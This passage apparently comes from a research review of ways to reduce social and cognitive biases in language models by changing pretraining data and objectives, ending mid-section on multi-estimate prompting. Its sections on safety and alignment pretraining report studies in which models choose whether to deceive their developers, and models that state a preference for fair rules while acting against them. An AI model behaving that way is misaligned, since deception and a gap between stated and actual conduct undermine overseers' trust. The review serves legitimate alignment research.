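In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last part of the training data for a family of open models they had trained themselves. Because they had kept the exact order of the data, they could return to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of pretraining (7% of the total) and repeat the rest with only the pronouns changed. They retrained four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried a longer version that covered the last 21%.

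Their main test was WinoBias, a set of sentences that each mention two occupations. For example, the model is given a sentence in which a mover asks a librarian where the books are, and has to choose whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score is the share of stereotypical choices, and 0.5 means no bias. It fell in every retrained model, and the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. The gender score on CrowS-Pairs also fell, most clearly in the larger models. Retraining made the models only marginally worse at predicting the last word of a passage.

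So a preference that forms early can still change near the end of pretraining. But the swap only replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones, so these models finished training on text with almost no masculine pronouns rather than on balanced text. If half the occupations are stereotypically female, a model that always answers "her" will score exactly 0.5, even if it still links librarians with women and movers with men. The largest model scored below 0.5, which a general shift towards "her" can't explain, so it had probably changed its associations with particular jobs as well.

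Biderman and colleagues trained one copy of each model, because repeating the training for the whole family with 25 random seeds would have cost about $10 million. The largest of the four models took 33,500 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), so even the last 7% of its training takes about 2,300.

### Rewriting a whole corpus

Swapping words by rule produces errors. One existing tool turned "her friends cheek" into "him friends cheek". For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) instead paid 524 crowdworkers to rewrite 98,583 passages so that they referred to a different group, then trained a model called the "perturber" on the results. It takes a passage, a word in it and a target group, and changes everything that refers to the same person as that word. It can change gender, race and age.

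They ran the perturber over the training corpus of RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks. In each 256-token stretch, they randomly chose one demographic word and a new group for it. The corpus stayed the same size. They then trained one model from scratch on 16 gigabytes of the rewritten text and another on 160 gigabytes. The table compares these models with RoBERTa models trained on the original text.

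| Test | 160 GB, original | 160 GB, rewritten | 16 GB, original | 16 GB, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions treated differently: gender | 40.6% | 35.7% | 36.1% | 19.9% |
| Descriptions treated differently: race | 28.4% | 27.6% | 27.3% | 23.8% |
| Descriptions treated differently: age | 36.4% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 38.9% |
| Association tests that found a bias | 60.0% | 36.7% | 53.5% | 40.0% |
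| CrowS-Pairs: gender | 55.0% | 51.5% | 52.3% | 51.9% |
| CrowS-Pairs: race | 53.9% | 57.6% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| CrowS-Pairs: age | 66.7% | 63.2% | 50.6% | 63.2% |

Lower is better in the first four rows, and 50% is the target in the last three. Most scores improved, but results were mixed on CrowS-Pairs, the least precise of these tests. It has 262 pairs about gender, so the fall from 52.3% to 51.9% is a difference of one pair, and the apparent jump in age bias from 50.6% to 63.2% is a difference of 11 pairs out of 87. The 160-gigabyte comparison has another weakness, because a different team trained the original model.

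Rewriting the text did not visibly reduce the models' ability. On six language tasks, the smaller models averaged 83.3 with either corpus, and the larger ones averaged 84.3 with the original text and 84.7 with the rewritten text.

Qian and colleagues also trained each model further on particular tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and counted how often its answer changed when the perturber changed the people in the question. For the larger models, the rate was 4.66% with no rewritten text, 3.57% with a rewritten pretraining corpus, 3.23% with rewritten task data and 3.19% with both. Rewriting the pretraining corpus therefore made almost no difference once the task data had been rewritten. The smaller models benefited more from the combination, with a rate of 3.39%, compared with 4.25% and 4.08% for the separate changes. The same perturber supplied both the training text and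 the test, which probably makes all of these results look better than they are.

Some problems with this method wouldn't show up in tests of language ability. The perturber changed Queen Victoria to King Victor, who never existed, and a model trained on such text may learn false history. Training on the changed text also weakens harmless associations along with harmful ones, including some that a medical model needs, such as the link between certain diseases and women, who get them more often. Qian and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and suggest teaching the perturber not to change references to known people.

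### Editing only the documents that might matter

Rewriting a whole corpus shows that the text matters but not which part of it. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a more selective procedure:

1. Select the test questions on which a model shows the behaviour at some checkpoint.
2. Search the training text just before that checkpoint for documents that might have caused it.
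3. Edit those documents, return to the previous checkpoint and train again over the edited stretch.

To study gender bias, they used WinoBias in a different form. The model is given "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and has to identify which of the two "she" refers to. They selected pairs of sentences in which the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. Then, in every document in the stretch that mentioned one of the occupations concerned, they changed "he" to "she" near typically male jobs and, in separate runs, "she" to "he" near typically female jobs.

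| Model and edit | Sentence pairs tested | Documents edited | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, typically male jobs | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B, typically female jobs | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B, typically male jobs | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B, typically female jobs | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences shrank in all four cases. The smaller model had both the larger gap and the larger reduction. This result is better evidence about associations than the Pythia result, because the pronoun is given in the question, so a general tendency to produce "she" can't help the model answer.

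When only the pairs that a model gets wrong in a stereotyped way are chosen, the gap on those pairs is 100 points by construction at the original checkpoint, so almost any retraining will reduce it. Even training twice on identical text gives slightly different answers, which Nadkarni and colleagues attribute to how the work is split between processors. To account for this, they also retrained on the unedited text and compared the two, with three runs of each. The results for the 7B model are still based on very few sentences.

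Part of the gap remained after the edit. The model had already trained on unedited text, and a document can suggest that developers are men without using a pronoun. A parallel experiment on facts had a similar outcome. Removing the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", made models less likely to learn it, but their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Nadkarni and colleagues had to replace every document that mentioned either half, which was 17% to 44% of the stretch, to suppress the learning completely.

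These edits were also very short. In the 1B model they lasted 500 steps, less than 0.03% of pretraining, and the model was tested immediately afterwards. If the imitation argument is right, its old associations would have returned with further training on ordinary text. This problem didn't arise with the Pythia swap, which lasted until pretraining ended. Nadkarni and colleagues didn't report the models' general ability after the pronoun edit, but changing fewer than 1% of tokens is unlikely to have reduced it much.

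### A cheap model for testing changes to the corpus

The high cost of pretraining is one reason such experiments are rare. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) looked for a cheaper substitute in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train good models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. The training text includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Their model, a small relative of BERT (an older model that fills in missing words), trains in about 30 GPU-hours instead of more than 500.

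A substitute is useful only if it responds to bias-reduction methods as the larger model does. To test this, Trhlik and colleagues applied six existing methods to both models after pretraining, some in separate versions for gender and race. They measured bias by averaging CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores, and ability by averaging three tests of grammar and basic world knowledge.

One of the six methods was a debiasing loss. The researchers trained the finished models to work out whom a pronoun refers to, adding a term to the training objective to counteract stereotypes and a penalty to protect what the models had already learned. Of the four methods that involved further training, this one reduced bias the most but also harmed the models' abilities the most. The result gives little information about pretraining, because nobody used the loss during pretraining. Another method, which removes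 information about a protected group from a model's internal states, reduced bias when aimed at gender, but when aimed at race it didn't reduce bias and made the models less accurate.

Across all the methods, the changes in the small model and in BERT had a correlation of 0.98. This figure is calculated from the weighted combinations of bias and ability that agree best between the two models, so with so few methods even unrelated models would often score fairly high. A correlation of 0.98 is still hard to dismiss, but the 0.80 for a second BabyLM model, trained for far longer on the same small corpus, is much less convincing.

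They then pretrained the small model on altered versions of its corpus. The table compares each version with training on the original text.

| Change to the corpus | Amount of text affected | Bias | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a gender-swapped copy of each sentence with a gendered word | Corpus grows by 59% | Clearly lower | Slower to develop, then nearly normal |
| Control: add copies of random sentences | Same number of sentences | Slightly lower | Same loss as with swapped copies |
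| Rewrite toxic sentences with Llama 3.3 70B | 3.39% of sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
| Remove toxic sentences | 3.39% of sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly worse |
| Control: remove random non-toxic sentences | Same number of sentences | Smaller reduction than from removing toxic ones | Same loss as from removing toxic ones |
| Rewrite with the perturber from Qian and colleagues | 84.9% of passages | Lower than with swapped copies | Slightly better |

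Adding swapped copies is called counterfactual data augmentation. It both balances the genders and repeats a lot of text, and the control with random copies helps separate the two effects. Repetition alone caused the loss of ability but little of the reduction in bias. The loss of ability makes sense because Trhlik and colleagues stopped every run after about 140,000 steps, enough for 20 passes through the original corpus but fewer than 13 through the enlarged one, so the model saw each original sentence less often. Four runs with swapped copies and different seeds produced similar curves.

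Rewriting toxic sentences helped much less than deleting them, and the reason is less obvious. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that Llama added its own style and biases to the corpus. The instruction they gave it could also be responsible. They told Llama to make each sentence no longer toxic or hateful "without changing its meaning". A polite sentence can express the same stereotype as a rude one, while deleting the sentence removes the stereotype too.

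The perturber did best overall, and its results resemble those of Qian and colleagues while using about an 800th of the computation. It mostly changed gender, which it altered in 79.0% of passages, compared with 5.9% for race. Trhlik and colleagues left out age because rewrites that changed it contained more errors. The slight gain in ability might come from the perturber also fixing badly written sentences.

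BabyLM models differ greatly from current assistants because they learn from a tiny corpus and fill in blanks instead of writing answers. Trhlik and colleagues recommend them only for finding promising methods, which researchers would then have to test on larger models. They also say that models trained to predict the next token need their own substitute that takes little compute to train.

### Whether a better score means fairer decisions

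Most of these experiments focus on gender, partly because it is easy to edit. English marks gender on very common words such as "he" and "her", whereas a text may never mention a person's race, and "black" is often just a colour. Class and disability are even harder to swap without rewriting the surrounding story. Success with pronouns is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work for other groups. None of these experiments measured anchoring or framing.

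A further problem is that the tests mostly compare the probabilities of sentences or ask whom a pronoun refers to. Nobody gave the retrained models a set of résumés to rank. Qian and colleagues cite conflicting research on whether such scores predict bias in later tasks. Some studies found that correcting a model before training it for a task still helped afterwards, while others found no correlation between the scores and bias in the later task. Their own tests also conflict: the larger model trained on rewritten text looked slightly less biased about race in a test comparing descriptions of people but more biased on CrowS-Pairs. The hiring game with invented groups is another reason not to treat a good stereotype score as a sign of fair decisions.

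### What filters remove besides toxic text

Deleting toxic sentences is the simplest of these changes, and many developers already filter their corpora. In the BabyLM experiment, it reduced bias with little measured harm to the model, but the tests couldn't detect what else the model had lost. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they found. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even rarer in the data.

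One reason is that some filters look for words and ignore the context. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters over a sample of English web pages. Two were word lists and two were classifiers. They then examined the sentences that at least one filter had flagged. A list of sexual words, which developers had used to clean the well-known web corpus C4, was responsible for many of the flags:

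| Sentences flagged by at least one filter that mention | Flagged by the list of sexual words |
|---|---|
| Transgender people | 76.8% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% |
| Women | 61.4% |
| Men | 47.3% |

These percentages don't show how much text about each group a filter would remove. Suppose the four filters together flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 200 of 1,000 about another. If the list accounts for 77 of the first group's flags and 97 of the second's, its share is higher for the first group (77% against 48.5%), but it removes more sentences about the second. The filters also differed, and a list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a smaller share of the sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than of those about cisgender people (5.7%).

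But the filters make mistakes. The one developed for the Dolma corpus flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues and would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters had flagged. That figure probably overstates the error rate, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. All four filters also passed 2,948 sentences that a newer safety model classed as toxic or as harmful portrayals of people. A developer who uses such filters may therefore remove harmless text about minority groups and keep some abusive text.

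Filtering a corpus can also leave a model less able to recognise abuse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo 1B on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added increasing amounts, up to 25%, of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity. A moderate amount also improved general knowledge, although these models were trained on more text in total, which may explain part of that gain.

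The base models also wrote more toxic text, but the toxicity ranking reversed once Li and colleagues tried to correct the models. The table gives the toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of prompts about 13 demographic groups.

| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
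| Training on examples of good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity while it writes. Li and colleagues think that it works better when that direction doesn't overlap with others. They measured the overlap for a concept $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

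where $v_i$ is the direction that represents the concept, scaled to length 1. If the value is close to 1, suppressing this concept also suppresses another. Some overlap is unavoidable when a network has more concepts than dimensions. In a toy network with 12 patterns and only 4 dimensions, at least two directions must overlap by 0.43 or more. When Li and colleagues gave this network more examples of a rare pattern, the pattern's overlap with the others fell sharply. A model that has read little abuse may similarly represent it in a direction shared with something harmless.

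Weak steering barely reduced the model's ability. Its average loss on ordinary web text was 2.65 when it was trained with 4chan text and 2.63 when it was trained without it. Strong steering cut toxicity to 2.6 in the model trained with 4chan text, but raised its loss to 3.23, a serious drop in fluency. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the corpus and rose again above that. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

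This is consistent with the BabyLM result, since in both experiments the base model looked better after training on cleaner text. But Trhlik and colleagues measured stereotypes and didn't test whether models trained on their cleaned corpora respond to later correction as well as models trained on the original text. Toxicity and stereotyping may also behave differently, because a model can recognise and avoid an insult more easily than a slight tendency to imagine engineers as men.

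## Proposed changes to training objectives and added text

Researchers who swap pronouns know in advance which words to change, but nobody knows what to change for anchoring or framing. The cross-tuning experiment linked these biases to the base model without identifying what in its training produced them. Itzhak and colleagues end their paper by suggesting three approaches: tracing a bias to particular training examples and excluding them, tracking bias scores during pretraining, and designing objectives that penalise biased behaviour. They didn't test any of these, but other researchers have tried similar methods on other problems, mainly toxic text, and their results give some idea of the drawbacks.

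### Tracing a bias to particular documents

Data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to something a model does. The direct way is to leave a document out, train again and compare, but nobody can do that for billions of documents. Influence methods estimate the answer from gradients, which record how a quantity would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. Let $f$ measure a bias, such as how much more probable the model makes surgery after the survival wording than after the mortality wording. In the simplest version, one training step of size $\eta$ on document $z$ changes the bias by about

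$$\Delta f\approx-\eta\,\nabla f(\theta)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ for the prediction loss on the document. A positive value means that learning to predict this document also made the model more biased.

Attribution works well when a few explicit statements cause the behaviour. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes training data altered to state false facts, for example that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. Removing the ten top-ranked examples for each altered item and retraining the model made it repeat the false facts less often.

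Toxicity is harder to trace. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used influence functions to look for its sources in a small model's training text, and *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Dropping the top-ranked 10% of documents cut toxicity by 10% at most. Dropping half of all documents cut it by 33% but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of text prediction. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Scoring single tokens worked much better. Penalising about 2% of tokens during pretraining cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten in models with up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency. Matlin and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that this works on a different corpus, or that it beats a toxicity classifier that needs little compute,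 once the compute used for attribution is included.

Framing would probably be harder still, because no single document contains it. In the invented corpus, which has 100 discussions with each wording, 70% of writers choose surgery after the survival wording and 45% after the mortality wording. To bring both rates to 57.5% by deletion, an editor would have to remove about 29 discussions that choose surgery after survival figures and 22 that reject it after mortality figures. That is about a quarter of the total, and there may be nothing wrong with any of them. Attribution could correctly identify all 51 as contributing to the bias without giving a reason to call any of them harmful.

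### Tracking bias scores during pretraining

Tracking takes the least compute of the three suggestions. The 30,000 tests by Malberg and colleagues need 60,000 prompts. At 500 tokens per prompt, running the tests on 100 checkpoints would take three billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the four trillion used to pretrain OLMo 2 1B.

A base model's bias scores may not predict the assistant's, so a developer who tests only the base model might miss a reason to intervene. The base OLMo-7B scored almost zero on the certainty effect and on both tests of belief bias, but the finished assistant's scores differed significantly from zero on all three.

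A better procedure would be to give copies of each checkpoint a short round of instruction tuning and test those copies. Each checkpoint would need several copies, tuned with different random seeds, because some bias scores change substantially with the seed. Testing 20 checkpoints with three seeds each would take 60 tuning runs. If the developer then adjusted the data until the scores improved, an independent test would require a second set of questions that hadn't been used to make the adjustments.

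### Penalising different answers to equivalent prompts

Itzhak and colleagues don't write out a penalised objective. A simple one adds a second term to the usual prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)}\Big[D\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid a),\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid b)\big)\Big]$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two prompts that should get the same answer, $D$ measures how much the model's answers to them differ, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency matters relative to prediction.

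In the surgery example, let $D$ be the squared difference between the two probabilities of recommending surgery, and let $\lambda=1$. The table compares three predictors trained only on the invented discussions.

| Predictor | Surgery, survival wording | Surgery, mortality wording | Prediction loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the corpus | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.650 | 0.062 | 0.712 |
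| Has the lowest total | 0.62 | 0.535 | 0.664 | 0.007 | 0.671 |
| Ignores the wording | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.682 | 0 | 0.682 |

The penalty reduces the framing effect from 25 points to 8.5. With $\lambda=10$, the effect would fall to about one point. The penalty takes roughly as much compute per token as ordinary training, so the main expense would be writing the pairs and checking that they are equivalent.

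If every training pair concerns surgery, the model could learn to treat survival and mortality figures alike in medical questions but still show a 25-point gap when an investment is described as having a "90% chance of a gain" rather than a "10% chance of a loss". The penalty and the bias score on any test built from the same pairs would still be close to zero. This is a realistic worry because Song and colleagues report that cognitive biases often return when the context changes, even after a correction has worked in one setting.

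The penalty can also teach a model to ignore wording that matters. If doctors quote mortality figures mostly for frail patients, the right rates of recommending surgery may be 0.45 for frail patients and 0.70 for the others. The penalised model, at 0.535 and 0.62, would recommend surgery too often to frail patients and too rarely to the others. The prediction loss would do little to prevent this in a real corpus, because discussions of one operation make up so little of the text that even with a small $\lambda$ the penalty would outweigh their effect on the loss.

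*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026), a position paper, supports such training with a similar limit. It argues that developers should require identical answers only for some sets of prompts, because models derive much of their power from inferring who is asking.

Researchers already use penalties like this one in fine-tuning. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) describes PPCL, a method that takes the prediction loss on two versions of a prompt and adds the distance between the answers, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For probabilities of 0.70 and 0.45, that distance is 0.032, which is also the extra prediction loss (0.682 minus 0.650) that a model has when it ignores the wording in the invented corpus. Another method, CoIN, brings the model's internal representations of equivalent prompts closer together and pushes apart those of prompts that look alike but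 mean different things. That could help with a pair such as "90% survival" and "90% mortality", where a model that had only learned to overlook small differences would make a dangerous mistake.

Neither method checks whether the shared answer is right. A model that recommends surgery with a probability of 0.95 under every wording receives no consistency penalty. The risk of consistent errors is greater in variants that use no labelled answers, which *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) also covers. These variants use the model's prediction for one wording as the training target for another, so a mistake can spread to every version of the question.

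Attempts to reduce social bias by changing the loss function have had mixed results. The debiasing loss that Trhlik and colleagues applied after pretraining reduced stereotypes but harmed model ability the most.

### An early experiment with human preferences

Changing the pretraining objective has reduced the toxic text that models generate. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, both tiny by current standards. They used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity and compared several ways to use the scores.

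One was unlikelihood training, which rewards the model for predicting acceptable sentences and for not predicting the others:

$$\sum_{\text{acceptable}}\log p(\text{token})+\alpha\sum_{\text{toxic}}\log\big(1-p(\text{token})\big)$$

Training maximises this sum, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second part. The best method overall, conditional training, was simpler. It puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of every sentence, trains on all of them as usual, and then prompts the model with a "good" marker when generating text. It lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Fine-tuning an ordinary model afterwards with the same feedback was much less effective.

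This is good evidence that a pretraining objective can suppress something undesirable without hiding it from the model, but the approach doesn't carry over easily to framing. A classifier can judge whether a single sentence is toxic, but judging whether "90% of patients survive, so I would operate" shows a framing effect requires comparing it with what the same writer would have advised after reading the mortality rate.

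### What could replace a pronoun swap

Changing "he" to "she" usually leaves a sentence equally plausible. No similar swap works for anchoring, because replacing 87% with 13% in a discussion of a budget only supplies a different anchor. The bias is in the relation between the number and the later estimate, so an editor would have to change the number and leave the estimate alone. That edit is correct if the number was randomly generated, but most numbers in ordinary text carry information. If the asking price of a house rises from $400,000 to $600,000, a valuer has some reason to raise the estimate too. The editor would therefore have to decide for each document whether the number should affect the estimate.

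Framing is easier to edit, because a survival rate of 90% always converts to a mortality rate of 10%. A writer could describe the same patient in two documents, one giving the survival rate and the other the mortality rate, and make the same recommendation in both for the same medical reasons. Some pairs would have to recommend surgery and others advise against it, or the model might learn to favour operations.

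The amount of added text matters. If the invented corpus has 100 discussions in each wording and a developer adds $n$ consistent ones to each, the gap in percentage points becomes

$$25\times\frac{100}{100+n}$$

Doubling the number of discussions halves the gap to 12.5 points, and reducing it to 2.5 takes nine new discussions for every old one. Even these reductions depend on the model treating old and new text alike. If all the new documents read like textbooks, the model could learn to be consistent only in text of that kind.

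Developers could also add worked examples of sound judgement. For example, an adviser might convert a mortality rate into a survival rate before making a decision, or write down an estimate before looking at anyone else's. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) used worked examples to reduce stereotyping, though in fine-tuning. They trained three models on 500 examples that worked through a short procedure, such as recognising a stereotype, reflecting on why it may be wrong and replacing it. Training alone produced modest and inconsistent improvements.

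### Safety-oriented pretraining data

AI safety research offers the closest evidence that added text can change a model's behaviour. That research deals with harmful requests and misbehaving AI systems, so it can show that the method is feasible but not that it would reduce errors of judgement.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of a web corpus. They gave each model ordinary instruction tuning with safety examples, then trained it further on school mathematics. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

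| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same plus conversations that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same plus lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning tags in harmful text, used to steer answers | 8.4% |

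Explaining harmful text made the model safer, but removing it made the model less safe. All the models looked about equally safe before the mathematics training, so a test at that point would have missed the benefit of the new pretraining data. Adding the warning tags only during instruction tuning left the rate at about 30%.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when such data first appeared in a 600-billion-token training run. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% of the run produced the safest base models. After the later mathematics training, starting at the beginning or after 20% worked best. Starting later also meant training on less safety data, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity.

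### Documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave like the AI systems they read about. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then mid-trained them on 50 billion. In two of the four versions, about 1% of the text consisted of generated stories, articles and papers about AI systems facing a tempting choice, such as whether to deceive their developers. The test posed 4,174 such choices, each with two options. The added documents covered the scenarios in about two-thirds of the questions.

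| Text about AI | Bad option chosen, scenarios in the documents | Bad option chosen, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped more than filtering did, and the effect extended to scenarios the documents didn't cover. It also persisted after instruction and preference tuning. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the assistant trained on good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary assistant. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. Scores on general ability tests fell by two to four percentage points.

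The one per cent amounted to about 2,800 documents for each scenario covered. Few web pages discuss those exact choices, so there may have been little other text to counteract the new documents. Survival and mortality rates, by contrast, are common on the web.

Training on documents about badly behaved AI made the base model worse, but after post-training that model chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model did. A developer who had judged the data by the base model's score would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

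### How much survives more demanding training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results with the same documents. The researchers added 340 million tokens of them to the training data of a model about the size of o4-mini, then trained it to reason with reinforcement learning. On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, good examples still led to better answers than bad ones, though by a smaller margin. On realistic conversations and tasks with software tools, it made no consistent difference whether the model had been trained on good or bad examples.

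Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, investigated when such effects break down. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an AI that follows a charter of fair rules instead of hiring the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and choosing the lowest price led to the same choice of crew. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%, although the model could still explain the charter and said it preferred the charter.

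That result matters for framing because people write or rate much of the post-training data, and people are prone to framing effects. A few hundred examples in which the advice changes with the wording might undo the effect of a much larger set of paired documents, leaving a model that can explain the framing effect perfectly but still shows it.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the documents covered but the fine-tuning never demonstrated. Adding the documents raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. The gains were smaller when the documents described the rules instead of giving worked examples. Text that shows consistent decisions is therefore more likely to work than text that only recommends consistency.

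Added documents can still influence what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), two models with identical fine-tuning learned different values because they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

### A small test for framing

No published experiment appears to have changed a model's pretraining and then measured anchoring, framing or a similar error of judgement. Training two models from scratch would be the cleanest test, but Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on one high-end processor for each of their models. A first test could use less computing by extending the training of an existing base model. OLMo-7B is a good candidate because its training data are public and its framing score was close to 0.5 after tuning on either of two instruction datasets, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

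Researchers could continue its pretraining on a billion tokens of ordinary text in four versions, three of which would include 10 million tokens of new medical cases:

- Ordinary text only.
- Paired cases, with the same facts in both frames and the same recommendation.
- Unpaired cases, each in one frame, with the same mix of recommendations. These would show whether reading more about medical decisions is enough.
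- Biased cases, in which the recommendation follows the frame. If these didn't raise the framing score, the test would be too weak to detect the effect of added text.

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or $4.2\times10^{19}$ for each version. A processor that performs $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second would need about 29 hours. Training each of the four versions with five random seeds would take roughly 600 hours, plus the time to give all 20 models the same instruction tuning.

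Five seeds per version are a reasonable minimum. If framing scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of $0.10\sqrt{2/5}$, or 0.063. That would be small enough to distinguish a fall of 0.15 from chance, but not a fall of 0.05.

The researchers would measure framing effects before and after instruction tuning, in new medical cases and in the management scenarios of Malberg and colleagues. A reduction only in the medical cases would suggest that the model had learned only the kind of pair it was trained on. They would also need prompts that look alike but differ in substance, such as 90% survival and 90% mortality, to check that the model still answers them differently. A fifth version could apply the consistency penalty to the same pairs, which would show whether changing the objective achieves anything that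 adding the text does not.

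## Trials of corrections made after pretraining

Researchers have tried to correct biases at several points after pretraining, with methods ranging from extra instructions to new rounds of training. Adding a sentence to a prompt takes almost no processor time, while extending a base model's pretraining to reduce its framing effect would take hundreds of processor-hours. If the sentence reduced the effect as much, developers would have little reason to change their pretraining corpora.

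### Instructions in the prompt

In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues tested the 30 biases in Malberg and colleagues' battery. They gave GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B the biased version of each question with an added instruction to "base your decision only on the objective facts and expected outcomes", and counted how often the models chose the same option as they had without the biasing element.

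| Bias | Same option, no instruction | Same option, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| In-group favouritism | 44.7% | 51.7% |
| Disposition effect | 82.4% | 62.8% |
| Mental accounting (treating money differently according to its source or purpose) | 33.4% | 16.8% |
| Hyperbolic discounting (impatience about the present but not the future) | 42.8% | 21.8% |

The instruction helped with framing, but the models still changed their answer about three-quarters of the time. Across all 30 biases, the instruction lowered the score by 4.4 points. Anchoring isn't among the five biases that improved most, so it can't have improved by more than 4.5 points.

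The score is crude because it counts only exact matches. If a model answers 60% without the biasing element, 80% with it, and 70% with both the element and the instruction, the instruction has halved the bias without changing the score. The researchers also seem to have compared the instructed answers with control answers given without the instruction. An instruction to consider expected outcomes could make a model more patient in both versions of a question about money, and that would count as an error even if it were an improvement. The fall of 21 points on hyperbolic discounting therefore suggests that the instruction may have side effects, but it doesn't reliably measure their size.

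The largest apparent success has a similar problem. The models chose the first option in 77–79% of opinion questions, and the measure of position bias improved by 40.5 points when the prompts included a note that the order was random. But the prompts with the note also listed the options in a different order. A model that always answered that living standards would "get better" would pick the first option in the original list and the third in the new one, so it would look less biased even though its answer was the same.

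### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve a guess by making a second one and averaging the two. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* tested a version of this on models by asking them to give five estimates in one answer and assign each a weight for its likelihood.

One experiment measured anchoring on factual quantities, with anchors that the prompt described as random. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. The index was

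$$\mathrm{AI}=\frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor})-\ln(\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor})-\ln(\text{low anchor})}$$

The index is 0 if the anchors have no effect on the model's estimates and 1 if the estimates move in full proportion to the anchors. If the true value is 100 and the model answers 120 after the high anchor and 90 after the low one, the index is about 0.35.

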